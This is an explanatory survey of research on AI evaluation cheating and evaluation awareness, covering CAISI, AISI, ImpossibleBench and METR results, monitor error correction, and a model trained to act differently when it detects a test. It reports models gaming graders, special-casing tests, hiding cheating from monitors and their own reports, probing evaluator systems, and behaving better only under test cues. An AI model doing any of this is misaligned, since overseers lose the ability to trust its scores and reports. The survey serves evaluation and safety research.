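The intended solution matters because challenge designers hide flags in many different places, and the judges often mistook a legitimate route for a shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the judges became much more reliable once they had the solution write-ups. Early versions of the system deliberately flagged too much, including every internet search. People could discard the false alarms and use them to refine the rubric, but they would have missed any case that no judge flagged. Disagreements between judges showed which rules were unclear. Rewriting the tested agents' instructions also reduced false alarms, because some of the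 old rules had banned things that CAISI considered reasonable.

The table gives the share of all runs that succeeded because of cheating.

| Benchmark | Task | Contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges | 0.3% | none reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in open-source software | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploiting a known software vulnerability | none reported | 4.8% |

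These percentages rest on very few cases. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models on 498 tasks each and found two solutions taken from newer versions of the code and five, all from o4-mini, that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so the 4.8% probably reflects those tasks more than any model's tendency to exploit loopholes. CAISI treats all the figures as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

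*Every Model Cheats* reports a far higher cheating rate on 23 of the Cybench tasks. The models had web search and no rule against looking up answers, and 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. CAISI counts cheating as a share of all runs, which here would be about 15% of 506, or about fifty times CAISI's 0.3%. The 22 models were mostly newer, which may explain part of the difference. Another part comes from the study's broader definition, which included any pass whose transcript showed signs of cheating, while CAISI counted only solutions that the cheating produced.

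In the same study, the judge overlooked cheating deep inside transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searches every message for suspicious commands and search terms. The program can't distinguish an attack on the intended target from a search for leaked answers. The judge therefore reviews each case where the two disagree in context, and a person settles any that remain. Evaluators have to decide separately how much to penalize the model for a confirmed case.

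### Five models at AISI

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often newer models try to cheat on AISI's own capture-the-flag tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and serves as a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definition covers failed attempts and doesn't require intent to deceive. AISI labelled each run using a *monitor*, here a language model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases people had found by hand.

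The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The highest and lowest rates clearly differ, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

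AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of training matter more. Five models from two developers are too few to rule out a modest trend, although *Every Model Cheats* also found no systematic relationship among its 22 models. AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model took unauthorised actions at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI ran that test in simulated scenarios with some of the model's safeguards switched off, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the question of a trend is still open.

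Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading transcripts, though it would take much less work. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

A model's written reasoning was also weak evidence of whether it had cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 decides at each step whether to reason, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote no reasoning about the action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so a transcript that mentions the rule doesn't prove that the model followed it.

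In one run, AISI had misconfigured the task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to complete it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This attempt set off a security alert, but AISI reports no damage or leak.

### Impossible tasks

Other researchers deliberately make tasks impossible so that nobody has to judge whether a pass was earned. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Suppose the specification asks for a function that doubles a number, and one test checks that 2 gives 4. A *one-off* change makes 5 the expected answer in that test, while a *conflicting* change keeps the test and adds another that requires 5. The agent's instructions give the specification priority over the tests. No solution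 that follows the specification can pass, so every pass is a captured output and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

A language model wrote the changed tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues then checked that both the known correct solution and an empty one failed, and removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This check can't detect a test file that is too broken to run, because every solution fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and left out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones, because the changed files did not compile, crashed when loaded or lacked a file they needed. Even most cheating agents would fail these tasks, so keeping them would probably make cheating look rarer than it is.

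GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the output needed to pass it.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models.

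| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The cheating rate doesn't follow the models' strength, since Sonnet is the middle model of the three. Every cheat was a special case written to satisfy the faulty test, and one special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. Repeated failure didn't drive the models to cheat. Of 55 cheats, 16 were already in the agent's first draft, before it had run any test. The 55 include nine from runs with a warning that an AI reviewer would read the transcript.

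Ghosh also asked each model for a final report on its work, and all 55 reports on cheated runs mentioned the special case. This result looks better than AISI's, though the cheats were simple and anyone could read the code. Before Ghosh asked, Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheated runs. An admission is therefore useful evidence of cheating, but a model that admits nothing may still have cheated to pass.

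Impossible tasks also provide labelled examples for testing monitors. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code spans many files. In one missed case, the agent justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Ghosh's judge, a 2026 model, caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, but it was tested only on the short puzzles, so it isn't clear whether newer judges can reliably catch cheating in code that spans many files.

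### Hidden second checks

Impossible tasks measure what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, but they don't measure how many passes on ordinary tasks are captured. An evaluator can investigate those passes with a second set of tests that the agent never sees.

*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents visible tests for individual features and keeps hidden tests that combine those features. For a database program, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and a hidden test may require all three at once. Every model could pass the visible tests on every task, but the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with task complexity.

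Only part of the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests is due to capture. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain a mistake. Its monitor therefore looks for positive evidence, such as values copied from the visible tests into the code. An evaluator could also give the task to an agent that sees neither set of tests. If that agent scores 90% on the visible tests and 75% on the hidden ones, 15 points of another agent's gap may be due only to the hidden tests being harder.

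Planted shortcuts make a gap easier to interpret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not the held-out part, so an agent that relies on it does well on the public part and loses that gain on the held-out part. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds in shortcuts whose use a program can detect with certainty. Neither method can find unplanted shortcuts.

### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

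On ordinary tasks the evaluator usually has to rely on a monitor that makes mistakes in both directions. Its *recall* is the share of captured runs that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean runs that it flags. Suppose the recall is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 2%, and 5% of runs are truly captured. In 1,000 runs, the monitor then gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
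|---|---|---|---|
| Captured runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean runs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags 5.9% of runs, and 19 of the 59 flags, about a third, are false alarms. The flagged share is close to the true rate only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. The same monitor would flag 2.8% of runs if the true rate were 1%, and only 25.4% if it were 30%.

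An evaluator who knows the monitor's error rates can work backwards. Write p for the flagged share, r for the recall, f for the false-alarm rate and θ for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the flags are a mixture of true hits and false alarms:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f) = (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05.

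This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, with r and f measured on human-labelled outputs. The estimator corrects the rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong or where the ten missed runs are.

When captured runs are rare, the result depends heavily on f. Suppose the 2% came from 200 clean runs, of which the monitor flagged four. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.8% to 5%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 6.5% down to 1%, before allowing for uncertainty in the recall. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate becomes negative if the flagged share falls below the false-alarm rate. In that case the data can't distinguish a low rate from zero. The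 estimate is also unstable when r and f are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

That paper also points out that reusing measured error rates for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. Reusing them for another kind of task requires a similar assumption. For example, a monitor might have 88% recall on short puzzles and 50% on large projects, roughly the difference that Zhong and colleagues found. If 10% of the runs on large projects are captured and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the monitor flags 6.8% of those runs. Correcting that figure with the recall from the puzzles gives an estimated capture rate of 5.6%, little more than half the true rate.

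### Estimating what the monitor misses

People can measure the false-alarm rate by reading a sample of runs and checking what share of the clean ones the monitor flagged. Recall is harder to measure because missed cases are rare among the unflagged runs. In the example, only 10 of the 941 unflagged runs are captured, so someone who reads 100 unflagged runs at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding no captured ones.

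Evaluators can instead mix known captured transcripts, say 100 of them, into the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. If people have also confirmed 40 of the monitor's flags on real runs, the real runs probably include about 40/0.8 = 50 captured ones, of which the monitor missed about ten.

This works only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as the real ones. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a filter for malicious instructions hidden in the text that AI agents read. The filter caught 86% of the original attacks, 97% of altered versions and 99.9% of synthetic ones. Likewise, a monitor for captured runs might have 95% recall on planted cases but only 60% on real ones. If it found 40 confirmed cases, evaluators would estimate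 that it had missed about two, when it had actually missed about 27.

Cases that people found by hand, like those AISI used, may also be easier than average, since people notice obvious cases more readily. Passes on impossible tasks avoid this problem because they include the cheats that no reader would have spotted, but they represent only one kind of cheating. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, recommends reviewing runs that the monitor did not flag and using synthetic cases where real ones are too rare. It also suggests reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and runs in which a model solved a hard task after failing easier ones. Evaluators have to repeat the whole validation whenever they change the model behind the monitor, and the estimate stops being valid if a developer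 trains the tested model against the monitor.

### Properties without a reference solution

Most of this evidence comes from tests of coding and hacking skill, where a judge can compare a transcript with an intended solution, such as the correct patch. Tests of honesty or harmlessness have no such solution, so their reviewers lack the information that made CAISI's judges reliable and will probably raise more false alarms. The labels are also less certain. For subjective properties, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who don't know the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's recall and false-alarm rate then measure its agreement with those raters, and the corrected figure is the rate at which the raters would have found a problem.

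*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company's review of its own customer-service agent, which takes food and drink orders. The review compared an automatic quality check with an exhaustive human reading. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check failed none of the conversations. The correction doesn't help here, because the formula divides zero by zero if r and f are both zero.

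The judge model behind the check had recorded many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled carts or order confirmations. But its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice, and the software that issued the final verdict never read those scores. The notes would have fit in an "other" category like CAISI's, though someone would still have had to read them. A rubric for honesty also needs such a category, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might mislead.

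Some properties allow a substitute for the reference solution. The MASK honesty benchmark, for example, uses the answer the model gives when it is not under pressure. Evaluators could also adapt the idea of impossible tasks by asking a model about the career of an invented scientist. Any confident description of that career is false, so if the honesty judge passes one, the evaluator has found a false pass without consulting an expert. Like MASK, this method tests for false statements but not for misleading silence.

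### The cheating rate as an alignment measure

A cheating rate shows which scores to distrust. It also directly measures an alignment property, namely whether a model does what its users want when a shortcut would score better. But small changes to the instructions can change the rate enormously.

| Source | Model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Told to stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
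| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Given a way to hand the task to a human | 54% | 9% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Told that the session is recorded | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Told not to write special cases for tests | 37% | 2% |
| *Every Model Cheats* | Average of 22 models | Given a list of banned actions and a threat of failure | 33% | 8.5% |

Other agents can affect the rate too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) presents evidence that cheating can spread among agents, based on 17 experiments with impossible tasks. Cheating spread even though the instructions forbade it and told every agent to write "ABORT" if it could not complete the task as specified.

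Each of these figures applies to one setting, and none is the model's true cheating rate. An evaluator should choose the setting that resembles how people will use the model. If users write loose instructions, GPT-5's 92% is more relevant than its 1%. The 1% shows that the model can follow an explicit rule, but not that it would work out what the user wanted on its own.

Comparisons between models also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Every Model Cheats*, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of 23 tasks without a rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried on three. Under the strictest prompt, Claude tried on none and Gemini on three, a difference that could be due to chance. The strictest prompt also changed how models cheated. Cases of searching the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but cases of searching the evaluation's own files rose from 15 to 20.

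A low cheating rate can also come from a model that solves very few tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the 22 models that never tried to cheat, and it solved at most one of the 23 tasks under any prompt. A developer choosing by cheating rate alone would have picked DeepSeek-R1.

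## Tests the model can recognise as tests

A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats in tests, but users care whether it cheats in their own work. Alignment properties concern behaviour everywhere, including where nobody is checking. A model that can recognise tests could therefore behave well only during them and get a perfect score without having the property, even if the scorer made no mistakes. The difference between tests and real use usually matters less when measuring ability, because a model can't display an ability it lacks, although it can hide one it has.

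*Evaluation awareness* means that a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test. Many researchers also use the term for recognition alone, but a model can recognise a test and behave as it always does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honesty judge no longer makes any errors. A model takes 90% of test questions for a test, and also 10% of ordinary users' questions. It answers honestly 95% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, but its honesty in ordinary use is only 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5. The gap is the product of two differences:

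gap = (0.90 − 0.10) × (95 − 60) = 28 points.

The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour outside them is the product of two factors. The first is how much more often the model believes it is in a test when it is in one than when it isn't. The second is how much that belief changes its behaviour. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. The gap is proxy capture if optimisation produced it, for instance through training that rewarded honesty only on prompts that looked like tests.

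### Accident or strategy

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can depend on features of its tests. The dependence is *incidental* when the model has come to rely on some regular feature of the tests and fails without it, and *strategic* when the model uses the feature to pursue different objectives in different settings.

In a simulated example, agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the tests, but are there only half the time in ordinary use. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way, so its dependence on them is incidental. A strategic agent also minimises the number of steps it takes, following the safe path where guardrails are dense and taking a shortcut through the lava where they are not. In 100,000 test runs, the strategic agent failed 0.008% of the time,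 and an agent that always avoids lava failed 0.009% of the time. Outside the tests, the strategic agent failed 48.4% of the time and the lava-avoiding agent 0.024%.

The strategic agent needs only a rule about guardrails, not humanlike intent. The distinction between the two agents still matters when fixing the tests, because varying them will probably expose an agent that needs guardrails, while a capable strategic agent may find another cue that it is being tested.

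### What finite tests can identify

Santos-Grueiro's main result concerns what an evaluator can infer from behaviour alone. An *evaluation regime* E is a fixed test protocol that produces a finite set H_E of interaction histories, out of the set H of all possible ones. A *hypothesis* θ specifies how the model would behave in every history. The model may also see a signal z, such as a style of prompt, and its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of action a after history h, given z. The model is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about the regime, even if the signal doesn't identify the test with certainty.

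The result rests on three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose behaviour depends on z.
3. Two of the hypotheses behave identically in H_E and differently elsewhere.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's actions, averaged over the signals that occur in the test. The hypothesis that the model complies everywhere and the hypothesis that it complies only when tested give the same action probabilities in the test, so they give every record the same probability. The records are therefore not evidence for one hypothesis over the other, however many we collect with the same protocol. A perfect result shows only that the model complies when tested.

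The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The proof would hold even for a model that saw no signal, because no finite test covers every input. The signal still matters because it lets a model treat the same request differently in a test and in use. Without a signal, an evaluator could test the most important requests and know how the model treats them.

A second result limits the damage. Write R for the regime (test or deployment, each equally likely) and Z for everything the model observes. If V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any set of actions, then

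V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I is the mutual information between Z and R, in natural units. Suppose the model's only cue lets it guess the regime correctly 60% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.20, so a model that misbehaves in 1% of test runs could misbehave in at most 21% of ordinary ones. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the limit on V is 0.86, which is little comfort. Since Z includes the task itself, a test that consists entirely of harmful requests gives information away even if each request looks natural.

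### The Chameleon model

Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to show that a language model can have such a policy. Each training request appeared under two opening instructions, one for tests and one for deployment. The model learned to output a label for "refuse" under the test instruction and a label for "comply" under the deployment instruction. On new requests with the same two instructions, it gave the right label every time. An evaluator who used only the test instruction couldn't have distinguished this model from one that refuses under both instructions.

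The model was much less reliable when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. It gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In two-thirds of cases it gave no valid label, and all but one of the 960 valid labels were refusals, whichever setting the instruction described. It had apparently learned the wording of the instructions instead of the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that results under a standard test instruction are fragile. But an evaluator could also have exposed this particular model with a few paraphrases, and it would be harder to expose a model that understood what a test is.

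The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a test-dependent policy when someone aims for one, but not whether training without that aim does so, or how often. Santos-Grueiro stresses that the theorem doesn't make tests useless. Tests can still detect failures and establish how well a model complies within the settings they cover. A pass is also evidence about other settings if measurements of real models give good reason to think that training seldom produces models that comply only in tests.

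### How often models recognise tests

Models easily recognise standard safety tests. According to The Decoder's account of research at OpenAI, a model asked whether it was being tested said yes in 98.9% to 100% of standard safety tests and 5.4% of real conversations. The left-hand factor in the gap formula is then about 0.94, close to its maximum. Asking the question may make a model suspicious, but *metagaming*, or reasoning about its developer's oversight, also appeared unprompted in up to 76% of standard tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

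Anthropic checks whether a model recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), quotes the method and results from the system card, the testing document released with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's belief about being tested to a concrete choice.

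| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This is closer to evaluation awareness than a count of suspicious remarks is, because it requires an effect on the model's choices. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model might think "this is a test, so I should be careful" or "this is a test, so nobody can get hurt". Both thoughts could earn a 6, but the first would make the model look safer than it is, and the second more dangerous.

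### How much their behaviour changes

Recognising a test can make a model behave better, as evaluators fear. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with tests or fakery. They then suppressed some of these features by *steering* the model, which means changing its internal activity as it runs. When they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Its behaviour moved towards that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the newer model's apparent improvement may have depended on recognising the tests.

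Steering provides stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal state themselves, but it is crude. A model that can't notice suspicious content may fall for a trick it would otherwise have resisted, which would raise misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test. Suppressing equally prominent features unrelated to fakery would be a useful control.

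A comparison with real use gave the opposite result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

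Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling them they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but naming the right or the wrong objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This makes sense if agents sometimes misjudge what is being tested, for example by mistaking a test of caution for a test of persistence and pushing past a warning. The safety scores in this study were too low, so they were not cases of proxy capture. But the same dependence on what agents think is being tested could make scores too high when a test's purpose is obvious, as it is in many safety tests.

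A good result can therefore have two explanations. In an evaluation by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The size and direction of this influence vary with the model and the test, so no single correction will work for all of them.

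### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes the opening parts of past conversations with real users and has a new model continue them. According to The Decoder, the model identified these simulations as tests about as rarely as it mistook real conversations for tests. Tasks in which an agent uses outside systems are harder to simulate, because a coding agent may call hundreds of tools and the simulation has to return a believable result every time.

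The method is also likely to miss situations that are rare in current traffic. A situation that arises once in a million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000. To find out what a model would do with a chance to sabotage safety research, an evaluator has to construct the situation, which reintroduces artificial cues. Recognition is also a poor measure of realism, because a model that conceals its suspicions would make an artificial test look realistic.

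Deployment records avoid this problem and are the natural check of predictive validity, because they contain the behaviour that the evaluation is supposed to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents during internal use of a model built for long tasks. It had responded by pausing that use and building new evaluations from the failures. Improvement on these evaluations was followed by safer behaviour in production. But developers can learn from a failure this way only after it has happened. They also learn only from misbehaviour that somebody detects, and a model that behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching is likely to do so where detection is weakest. Outside evaluators mostly can't compare test results with deployment records because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations with them.

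An evaluator should report the size and direction of the gap between a model's behaviour under test and in real use next to the score. To estimate it, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without obvious test cues, or match test situations to real ones as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track this gap, and cheema wants Anthropic to publish its estimates. When misbehaviour is rare, the measurement takes many runs. An evaluator would need about 760 in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. An average gap near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out, if behaviour under test is better for some models or tasks and worse for others. A small gap on everyday tasks is weak evidence that the gap is small on rare, high-stakes tasks.

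Evidence from inside the model could help where deployment offers no comparison. Steering is one source, and a more ambitious use of the same idea is to train the model to ignore the cues that distinguish tests from deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tested this on two open models with three planted faults: flattery of certain users about science, insecure code after a trigger, and leaks of memorised private data. A *probe*, a small classifier, predicts from the model's internal activity which setting it is in, while training adjusts the model to make the probe fail. The training could suppress all three faults without a measurable loss of usefulness.

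In the insecure-code case, the fault disappeared even though the probe could still read the setting. In some other runs, the fault disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model acts on the information. If the probe fails, the information may still be stored where the probe can't read it. Researchers still need data on behaviour in real use to find out whether an internal reading predicts anything.

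OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing. This is sensible when each method fails in a different way, but less reassuring when the model can recognise several of them.

### What METR thought the evidence supported

METR, an independent evaluator, has assessed more than once how well such evidence supports Anthropic's safety claims. In March 2026, it reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness might have reduced. The assessment had also missed some low-severity misaligned behaviours, so METR suspected that there were others. METR said it was more confident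 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing experience with earlier models, the way the current ones were trained and the results of the alignment assessment. It argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

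In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

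The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the company's argument without adding new tests. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. In both reviews, METR accepted the claim of low risk partly for reasons other than the alignment tests. In March these reasons included weeks of uneventful public use. In October the main one was the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable.

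## Scoring captured outputs

Suppose reviewers read the transcripts of 100 tasks and find 50 legitimate passes, 20 captured passes and 30 failures. The final score still depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 captured passes.

| Treatment of the 20 captured passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% |
| Count as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Discard | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
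| Deduct half a point for each | (50 − 10) / 100 | 40% |
| Cap each at a quarter of a point | (50 + 5) / 100 | 55% |

The model gets past the scorer on 70% of the tasks and does 50% as intended. It might have been able to solve any of the tasks it cheated on, so the share it could have done as intended lies somewhere between 50% and 70%, provided the reviewers found every capture. Discarding the captured outputs gives a figure inside that range because it amounts to assuming that the model would have solved those 20 tasks at the same rate as the other 80.

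This uncertainty mostly disappears when the test measures an alignment property instead of an ability. If the honesty judge passes an answer that experts reject, the answer is dishonest, even if the model could have written an honest one. After tuning, the judge passed 80 of 100 answers, and 35 of those were false passes. Discarding the false passes would give a score of 45 out of 65, or 69%, while counting them as failures gives 45%, which is the experts' figure.

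With graded scores, a zero can be too harsh. An answer that deserves a 6 but gets an 8 because of its stock phrases is still worth a 6. The evaluator can delete the phrases, score the answer again and cap the original score at the new one. A cap works well when the evaluator knows what the exploit added. Otherwise it is arbitrary, like the quarter of a point in the table.

According to CAISI, evaluators can find the affected samples by hand and discard them if cheating is rare. If it affects many tasks, they can add a judge to the scoring system that automatically marks rule violations as failures. This advice is reasonable because when three runs in 1,000 are captured, counting them as successes or as failures changes the score by only 0.3 percentage points. In its revised instructions for CVE-Bench, CAISI also tells the agent in advance that an attempt will count as a failure if it causes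 the required outcome without exploiting the named vulnerability.

### Why discarding is biased

Cheating raises a model's score more on tasks it can't solve, so captured passes tend to cluster on hard tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate passes | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Captured passes | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Failures | 6 | 24 | 30 |
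| Pass rate after discarding | 87.5% | 25% | 62.5% |

Discarding the captured outputs removes 18 hard tasks and only two easy ones, so 60% of the remaining tasks are easy. If the evaluator gives the easy and hard sets equal weight again, the score falls from 62.5% to 56.25%. Even that is probably too high, since the model may have cheated on the hardest of the hard tasks.

The bias can also reverse a comparison. A second model that never cheats and passes 58 of the 100 tasks would rank below the first model, which scored 62.5%, although the second appears slightly better after reweighting. Discarding in effect gives the model that cheated an easier test.

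If the evaluator has the resources, it is better to close the loophole and run the 20 tasks again, because the evaluator can then measure what the model does without the loophole instead of assuming it. CAISI, for example, now runs its coding evaluations fully offline so that agents can't look up a fix.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. For these tasks, it defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that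 detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

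Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard rule. Counting the cheating attempts as successes multiplied the estimate by about 24, to nearly seven working weeks.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If those five were the only evidence about long tasks, changing the verdict on two of them would move the pass rate by 40 percentage points.

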